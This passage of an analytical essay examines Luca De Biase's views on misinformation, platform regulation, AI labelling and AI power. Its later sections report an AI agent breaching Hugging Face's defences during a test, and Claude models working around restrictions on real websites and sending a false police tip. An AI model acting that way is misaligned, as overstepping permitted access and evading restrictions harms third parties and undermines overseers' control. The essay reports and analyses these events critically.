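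Others have turned similar norms into standards auditors can apply. The Journalism Trust Initiative assesses a newsroom's independence, its fact-checking and corrections, and how openly it declares its owners and funding. It also tries to steer advertising towards outlets that meet the standard. This addresses the free-rider problem better than urging good practice does, because a newsroom that pays for checking may recover some of the cost.

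Noortje Marres (2018), in *Why We Can't Have Our Facts Back*, objects to part of this approach. She accepts that movements hostile to experts threaten knowledge, but thinks it is a mistake to respond with a "politics of demarcation", in which somebody draws a line between real knowledge and the rest. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* similarly favours argument among many human intermediaries over central control by law and technology. This criticism applies only partly to De Biase, because his method doesn't need a central authority and he said in 2016 that its content was still under discussion. But a commons of fact does need some line between what belongs in it and what doesn't.

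De Biase illustrates proportion with the example of climate change, with 99 percent of scientists on one side and 1 percent on the other. If a broadcaster holds 50 debates, each with one scientist from each side, dissenters make 50 of the 100 appearances. In proportion to scientific opinion, they would make one.

De Biase credits the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with making this consensus visible. The panel assesses published research and doesn't poll scientists, so the number must come from elsewhere. That figure fits a 2021 review by Mark Lynas and colleagues, who found that more than 99 percent of peer-reviewed climate papers agreed that humans are causing the warming.

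Experimental evidence supports his claim about perception. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler told people exactly how many economists stood on each side of a question. Those who also read a comment from one economist on each side thought the experts were less united than people who saw only the numbers did. An editor who reports the 99 percent and then invites one guest from each side may therefore still mislead the audience.

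Gallotti went further in his question to De Biase, saying that 89 percent of people want stronger action on climate change but do not realise they are a majority, partly because of false balance. The figure matches a survey in 125 countries that Peter Andre and colleagues published in 2024. In that survey, 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change, but people guessed on average that only 43 percent of their compatriots would. False balance in a debate between two scientists would directly mislead people about the climate rather than about each other's views. It may still contribute to this underestimate, though Andre and colleagues did not test that.

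De Biase also blames the "instrumental use of the obligation to contradict". He presumably means *contraddittorio*, the Italian convention that a broadcaster should let the other side answer. The convention makes sense for election campaigns and for climate policy, since agreeing on the cause of warming does not settle how heavily to tax petrol, but it misleads audiences when an editor applies it to a measurement.

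### From Ahref to the Rome Declaration

The Ahref Foundation, chaired by De Biase, tried to teach this method to citizens. Its platform, Timu, invited people to contribute information through "social information games" and asked them to disclose how they had researched it. In notes for a talk at MIT's Center for Civic Media, De Biase (2011) proposes Timu as a way for such contributions to gain credibility and influence the political agenda, given that citizens do not have a professional's incentives. The notes describe Timu's design but give no results.

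He called tools of this kind "civic media" and published a book titled *Media civici* in 2012. The foundation then worked with the Italian Senate's computing service on a study of such tools in parliament. Giulio De Petra (2013) announced the study that May in *I media civici in ambito parlamentare*. De Biase was not one of the study's editors.

Marchetti (2013) summarises the study in *I Media Civici*. The study adopts media scholar Henry Jenkins's definition of civic media as any use of any medium that fosters or amplifies civic engagement. But it concentrates on platforms designed for political participation from the start, unlike Facebook or Twitter. People could use them to mobilise supporters, inform themselves, answer consultations and deliberate. One example was LiquidFeedback, open-source software with roots in the German Pirate Party. In parliament, such tools could help individual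 senators, committees, or citizens submitting draft laws and petitions.

Marchetti also reports that participatory tools worked best locally, where government delivers most services, and that they risked becoming "useless showcases" without training for citizens and politicians. Both findings are awkward for De Biase, who is mainly concerned with national and European democracy.

De Biase also sat on the Chamber of Deputies commission that wrote Italy's Declaration of Internet Rights, according to Dialoghi di Pistoia. The commission, chaired by the jurist Stefano Rodotà, published the text in July 2015 after a public consultation. The declaration covers access to the internet, net neutrality, online knowledge and education, and the fair treatment of people on platforms. It has moral and political weight but doesn't bind any company.

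De Biase then moved to European policy as one of several dozen experts on Re-Imagine Europa's *Task Force on Democracy in a Digital Society*, chaired by the sociologist Manuel Castells. The think tank had already worked on the subject with ALLEA, the federation of European academies of sciences and humanities. ALLEA's *Democracy in a Digital Society* (2019) reports on a conference in Berlin about trust and evidence in public debate.

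Re-Imagine Europa's *The Rome Declaration on Media Ecology and Technology Diplomacy* is the fullest statement to come out of this work. Participants in an event at John Cabot University in Rome on 17 November 2022 drew it up afterwards and released it in February 2023 for Safer Internet Day. Eighteen people signed it, including De Biase as Re-Imagine Europa's research and media director, so no single sentence can safely be attributed to him.

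Several of its ten points are still close to his views. The signatories reject the "solutionist fantasy" that technology can create open democracies by itself, and call education the "vital humus" of good governance. They want civil servants to learn what technology can do, and engineers to learn what a public space for discussion should look like. They also admit that machine learning makes algorithms hard to trace, and ask for new expertise to assess the whole process.

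The declaration's concrete proposal is a European Technology Diplomacy Agency, which would build expertise for negotiating over technology and give priority to the harm that misinformation does to democracy. The declaration does not specify the agency's budget, legal basis or powers, or what the agency could do that the European Commission cannot.

The agency seems not to have got beyond a proposal. Re-Imagine Europa's *Siena Conference on the Future of Europe*, an account of a meeting held after Donald Trump's second election victory, describes different priorities. Erika Staël von Holstein, the think tank's chief executive and another signatory in Rome, argued there for treating media as critical infrastructure and building a "European Media Grid" rather than a "European Twitter". Another speaker wanted public infrastructure for civic media, which is closer to what De Biase had attempted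 at Ahref ten years earlier.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU already has a binding law on platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA). De Biase said at FBK that it rightly makes platforms "responsible for the content they convey". This overstates what the law does.

Under Article 6 of the DSA, a company that stores what its users post is not liable for illegal posts it does not know about. Once it learns of one, it keeps this protection only if it acts quickly to remove the post or block access to it. Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor what users post. Newspapers do not have this protection, and in Italy a court can convict an editor for failing to prevent a defamatory article. Much of the information that worries De Biase is legal, and the DSA does not make platforms liable for lawful falsehoods.

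The EU's Court of Justice has not gone as far as De Biase, who regards platforms as editors. In a 2021 case about YouTube, decided under the older law from which the DSA took its exemption, the court held that a platform does not lose that exemption merely by recommending videos to users according to their profiles.

The DSA's rules on systemic risk support his view better. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year how their design, including their recommendation algorithms, could harm fundamental rights, public health, elections and civic debate. They must also take reasonable measures against those risks, pay for an independent audit, and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

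These duties concern how the system works, and De Biase prefers systemic remedies to action against single messages, so the law fits his argument better than his description of it does. If platforms were liable for everything their users wrote, their safest course would be to delete anything doubtful, including some true statements.

Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened a formal investigation of X in December 2023 and issued the first fine under the DSA, 120 million euros, two years later. It fined X for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers. None of these charges concerned whether posts were true. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. This finding is much closer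 to De Biase's complaint about attention, but TikTok can still contest it or offer changes.

The charge about researchers matters for De Biase's whole argument, because outsiders cannot test what platforms do to information without seeing the data. Under the DSA, researchers can request data that is already public on a platform, and those vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks. The detailed rules for internal data took effect only in October 2025.

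In practice, access has been hard to get. Gallotti told FBK Magazine in April 2025 that his project on disinformation, AI4TRUST, had made several requests "so far without success", though he hoped for a constructive dialogue with the platforms. That October, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had imposed burdensome procedures on researchers.

De Biase helped found the Social Data Science Alliance, which calls for a space where researchers can get data on online social behaviour in line with the DSA. He told FBK that the goal was to "define a practice" for using the law, so that dealings with platforms become predictable. This is sensible because a right that each research team must negotiate from scratch mostly helps teams with lawyers. In an opinion piece, the Forum on Information and Democracy (2024) says that progress on data access is only a beginning, and asks public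 institutions and philanthropies to protect researchers as well.

Even with full access, researchers would have no right to change a feed and observe what happened. They could see what the feed contained and perhaps ask for the results of a company's own tests. The experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 needed Meta's cooperation, and similar experiments would still need it.

### Making platforms marginal

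De Biase calls the relationship between platforms and society "colonial". His most ambitious proposal at FBK, which went beyond regulation, was for people to put their relationships back at the centre of their lives by making platforms marginal, without shutting them down. People would "find the right proportions", limit the development of technology and restore the physical setting of their conversations, but he did not say who would set the limits.

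Evidence is mixed on whether using platforms less would do what he hopes. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who did so spent more time with friends and family, reported slightly higher wellbeing and became less polarised about political issues, but they also knew less about the news. A much larger study that Allcott and others ran before the 2020 election found no significant effect on polarisation. For De Biase the loss of knowledge is the more serious result, since he wants citizens to be better informed and leaving a platform does not by itself lead people to read newspapers.

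People also find it hard to leave a social media platform one at a time. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed on it. The average was 59 dollars, but the students would on average have paid 28 dollars for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave together. Many of them were on TikTok largely because the others were. This supports De Biase's view that the problem is collective. It is also why his advice to find the right proportions will not achieve much if each person follows it alone.

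A government could coordinate the change, but it would then be restricting where people speak. The Center for International Media Assistance in Washington (CIMA, 2023) warns that some governments use the threat of false information as a pretext to control the information space and attack independent journalism. People whom the established media ignore would lose most if platforms became marginal. The signatories in Rome also recalled that social media had raised hopes of freer expression, especially in countries where people were trying to win more freedom, but thought the result had often been the opposite.

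The objection has also become a diplomatic problem. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton from entering the country. It accused Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the DSA, of pressing American platforms to censor. The accusation doesn't fit the fine on X well, because that fine concerned transparency. It would be harder to rebut if European governments began deciding how large a part platforms should play in people's lives.

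De Biase's norms suggest a more cautious way to get part of what he wants. CIMA argues that outlets can be judged without interfering with their editorial independence if the assessment covers their procedures instead of individual articles. Public money could go to outlets that follow good procedures, and platforms could show more of their work. Everyone would still be free to publish and to scroll. Platforms would become marginal only if enough people preferred the alternatives, and the students' answers suggest that many would first want to know what everyone else would do.

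## Generative AI in the information environment

At FBK, Gallotti asked De Biase whether automatic word generators had made words overabundant. De Biase replied that people should treat the output of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, as "an additional document, nothing more", and check its reliability and consistency as they would with any document. He added that AI is not conscious and does not relate to people as humans do. His advice doesn't depend on that claim, since documents written by conscious humans also need checking.

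### Checking a chatbot's summary

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot about a fire at a chemical plant, and the chatbot answers that three people died and that the company had ignored two safety warnings. If the answer links to a fire service statement and a newspaper report, De Biase's rule works well, because the reader can open both pages, look for the claims, and see whether the newspaper did more than copy the statement.

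Without links, the rule is much harder to follow. Historians usually begin with who wrote a document, when and why. No witness to the fire wrote the chatbot's answer, and the same question may produce a different answer an hour later. The summary is then much like an anonymous tip. It suggests what to look for, but the reader still has to find the information again, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save.

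Poor sourcing was common in AI assistants' answers about the news in 2025. For "News Integrity in AI Assistants", the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31 percent. Models have improved a lot since then, so these rates are probably out of date.

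Even with better models, the quantity of claims to check remains a problem. If a summary makes ten claims, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, it has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one error. A reader who checks two of the claims at random has only about a 10 percent chance of finding an error. Checking all ten may take longer than reading the newspaper. As errors become rarer, each check is less likely to find one, so people have less reason to check.

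De Biase gave a partial answer at the same event, when FBK's president, Ferruccio Resta, asked about making decisions amid constant updates. He said it is up to people to choose sources they consider good and to decide how deeply to study each question. Most people already do this with newspapers, since nobody verifies every article.

This is sensible, but it replaces checking documents with trusting sources, and it is hard to know how far to trust a chatbot. It answers questions about everything, and accuracy on football results is little evidence of accuracy on chemical plants. Companies also replace the underlying model every few months. AI can make checking easier too, and Gallotti's AI4TRUST project combines it with a network of journalists and fact-checkers, but somebody still has to decide when an AI check is good enough.

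### An "organic" label

De Biase also mentioned a proposal to label AI-made images, and suggested a second label for content made by humans, "a kind of 'organic' brand for information", because AI images are multiplying. If machines come to produce most images, it makes sense to mark the others. People also have more incentive to label human work. In a column for Il Sole 24 Ore in July 2026, De Biase describes fake videos of doctors giving bad advice and finance ministers recommending investments. The people who make these videos don't want to label them, but a photographer who spent a day getting a picture would be glad to say so.

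European law starts from the opposite side, by marking what machines make. De Biase knows this law well and is not a detached observer of it, since he wrote a 2024 book on AI law with Roberto Viola, the head of the European Commission's digital department. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. Its main duties are:

- Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.
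- Companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, a realistic fake of a person, place or event, must disclose it.
- Anyone who professionally publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that too, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

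The Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market extra time to add the marks, so some older systems may not have had to comply in August.

The labelling duties are binding, and the accompanying code of practice is an optional guide to meeting them. Two news reports from June are therefore both right, though they seem to conflict. Dell'Omodarme (2026), in *Contenuti IA, UE adotta Codice su etichettatura obbligatoria*, called the labelling mandatory, while La Provincia Unica Tv's *L'Ue pubblica il codice anti-deepfake per i contenuti IA* (2026) called the code voluntary. The Commission followed the code with guidelines in July, which Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said would help people know when they are interacting with AI (Cuomo, 2026, *Più trasparenza per fornitori sistemi IA*).

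The exception for reviewed text matters most for De Biase. A newspaper can publish a machine-written article without disclosing that a machine wrote it, if an editor has reviewed it and the paper takes responsibility. Under this rule, who checked the text matters more than who wrote it, which is close to De Biase's own standard of verification and sourcing.

His organic label would exclude a machine-written article, however carefully an editor had checked it, but admit a story that a human had made up. It would have admitted nearly all the posts that the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg paid people to write under false identities during the 2016 American campaign.

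Labels about origin can also mislead readers about accuracy. In a 2024 study by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, Americans and Britons rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. Participants tended to assume that AI had written the whole article. An organic label might have the opposite effect and make careless human work seem more accurate than it is.

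De Biase did not say who would certify the label. Under EU organic farming rules, inspectors visit farms and can test produce for pesticide residues, but there is no equally reliable test for AI-written text. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023. In the company's tests, it had caught only 26 percent of AI-written samples and had wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written ones. Newer detectors do better, but an honest writer would be denied the label whenever one wrongly flagged their work.

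A certifier would therefore have to examine drafts, notes and recordings to see how people worked. Journalists who have promised a source anonymity would have good reason to refuse to share them. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association that launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025, relies largely on the author's word. Photographs are easier to certify because some cameras can attach a cryptographic signature when they take the picture, though a signed photograph can still show a staged scene.

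Mixed work is harder still. Food can carry the EU organic logo if at least 95 percent of its agricultural ingredients, by weight, are organic, but an article has no equivalent of weight. A reporter might interview six people, use AI to transcribe and translate the interviews, and then write every sentence herself. Another might ask a chatbot for a finished article and change a third of the words. Counting the words that AI had touched could easily make the second article look more human than the first.

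De Biase wanted a label that people could recognise immediately. A list of who did what, for instance that AI transcribed the interviews and the reporter wrote the text, would be more informative, but few readers would study one under every article.

### The OpenAI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its AI agents had broken through the defences of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. De Biase (2026), in *L'uso dell'AI nella guerra alla realtà*, called this "so-called incident" another episode in the anthropomorphisation of AI, the habit of describing machines as if they had minds. He said the story was not very transparent and mainly useful to Big Tech. In *Il caso OpenAI* (2026), a column published in Il Sole 24 Ore the day before, he had objected to the word "incident" because OpenAI designed the agent to get past defences of this kind.

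Some of this suspicion is reasonable. A story about a program that escapes makes the product sound powerful, and it draws attention to the machine and away from the people who set up the test. De Biase had made the same point about platforms when he blamed the people who built them.

The argument about design proves less than he suggests. A demolition crew knows how to knock down houses, but knocking down the wrong one is still an accident. The important questions are whether anyone had authorised the agent to attack Hugging Face and, if not, who ran a test that could reach a real company. Calling the event an incident doesn't excuse the people responsible.

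Researchers can also document what a model did without attributing a mind to it. "Unintended" can mean unintended by the developers, who can compare what they asked for with the record of what happened. Anthropic does this in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (October 2026), whose claims do not depend on whether Claude is conscious. It reports that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

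The answer to who benefits is mixed. Kettmaier (2026) writes in *Profanare l'intelligenza artificiale* that on 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack that an AI agent had carried out almost entirely by itself. This was presumably the same event, and if so, Hugging Face, as the victim, had its own reasons to publicise it.

Anthropic's disclosures were also poor advertising. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip" (October 2026). The delay and the company's investigation of its own product both support De Biase's complaint about transparency. An outside investigator with access to the logs would address both problems better than a change of vocabulary.

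### *Fondazione* and possibilism

De Biase develops his criticism of the companies' story in *Fondazione. I principi della civiltà artificiale* ("Foundation: The principles of artificial civilisation"), published by Apogeo in September 2026. *È pronto* (De Biase, 2026) introduces the book as the history of a civilisation that does not exist yet but "already dominates the world".

He calls it a civilisation because it is organised around a technology of knowledge that could affect everyone and every part of life. It does not exist yet because it is still forming inside an earlier civilisation guided by financial capitalism. It already dominates because powerful "technocapitalists" keep imposing their account of the future on Western debate, and people make decisions today as if that account were true.

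De Biase does not explain there why a technology of knowledge should produce a civilisation. Kettmaier (2026), in *L'intelligenza artificiale come progetto di civiltà*, offers an argument that would help him. Writing let memory outlive the people who held it, clocks let people coordinate their work, and printing created a public of strangers who read the same pages. Each changed what people could know and who could know it, and institutions changed with them. Kettmaier thinks AI belongs in this series because it affects how people produce knowledge, what becomes visible and how people judge its value. Recommendation algorithms mostly affected what becomes visible.

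The claim about stories is easier to test. Investors who expect AI to transform the economy pay for data centres now, and those data centres make the transformation more likely. De Biase wrote about this in February 2026, when Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX merged with his AI company xAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The column's headline described the Musk economy as a science fiction story with two doses of business.

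A few American companies may dominate the Western debate about AI, but a competitor can quickly upset their account of what it must cost and who can build it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it said had been cheap to train, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly 600 billion dollars of market value in a day.

De Biase reports that many people see a risk of a financial collapse comparable to that of 2007–2008. He gives no probability, but the sums are large enough to take the worry seriously. Anthropic had revenue of 17 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026 and about 895 billion in future spending commitments, according to Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter" (November 2026). The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. But revenue had been only 1.4 billion a year earlier, so a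 few more years of fast growth would make the commitments much smaller relative to revenue.

Whether a crash would resemble 2008 depends on who has lent to the AI companies. When dot-com shares fell after 2000, shareholders took most of the losses and the banks survived. In 2008 the losses hit banks that had borrowed heavily, and credit became scarce throughout the economy. De Biase mentions that the AI companies have gone into debt but does not identify the lenders.

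He also wrote in September that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk were agreeing to slow the development of the most advanced AI models. He gives no terms and cites no source, so his post alone does not establish that they reached an agreement. OpenAI did shelve a model that month, but "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026) attributes the decision to poor results in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

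Progress had not visibly slowed by late November. The evaluator METR reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. This doesn't rule out an agreement, since models released in November were probably well into development by September.

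Even a real agreement would be awkward for De Biase. He complains that the companies asked the American government to stay out and risked building very dangerous technologies without limits set by democratic legislation. If three executives privately decided how fast AI should advance, they might reduce the danger, but they would also be exercising the power he objects to.

De Biase says the future will probably not be the one the powerful imagine, though human imagination will certainly influence it. He says people might use AI to help with climate change, social polarisation, ageing populations, education and health, and insists that looking for such alternatives "is not optimism but possibilism".

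He may have had in mind the word's earlier use by Lucien Febvre, the French historian who was Braudel's mentor. In the 1920s, Febvre used it for the view that geography offers people possibilities but does not dictate what they do with them. Applied to AI, this view is a more careful version of "nothing changes everything". It also explains why De Biase thinks the technocapitalists' story is essential for understanding how the artificial civilisation begins, but not necessarily how it develops.

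Possibilism is a good reply to the claim that the future is fixed, but it is less help in choosing among possible futures or paying for them. A public health service that wants its own AI system still needs chips, data and engineers, and De Biase's list of problems does not cover where it would get them. Kettmaier addresses this more directly, writing that Europe needs the material strength to carry out its choices.

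Kettmaier (2026) also praises *Fondazione* in *Perché ci sono libri importanti da leggere?*, saying it explains how a story about the future can make human choices look inevitable. This praise is weak evidence of the book's quality, since De Biase had warmly reviewed Kettmaier's own book two months earlier.

### Delegation and AI safety

That book is *La coscienza delegata* ("Delegated conscience"), whose cover spells the author's name Kettmajer. In his review, *Kettmajer. La delega tecnologica assoluta e il futuro dell'intelligenza*, De Biase (2026) credits Kettmajer with bringing technological culture into contact with Christian thought. He says that Kettmajer's experience as an entrepreneur keeps him humble and realistic about the consequences of what people choose to build. De Biase's own rule, to treat AI output as a document, assumes that a person reads the output before anything happens.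 That assumption may not hold under the "absolute technological delegation" of the review's title, because an agent given a task may act before anyone reads its output.

De Biase's recent writing on AI is mostly about concentrated power, democratic limits and trust in information. These are questions of AI safety, and he also reports some employees' accusation that their companies lost sight of safety in the race for money. He writes much less about technical questions, such as how developers can tell whether a model will stay within its instructions, or how to stop it when it does not. In July he treated a possible example of such a failure mainly as a problem of storytelling.

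The two sets of questions overlap more than this emphasis suggests. A parliament can't set sensible limits on agents without knowing how often they exceed their instructions, and at present it relies largely on the companies for that information. De Biase's rule still helps when an agent's action is a document, like the false tip in Philadelphia, which ended up marked as spam. But when an agent deletes a file or makes a payment, nobody gets to verify the action first.
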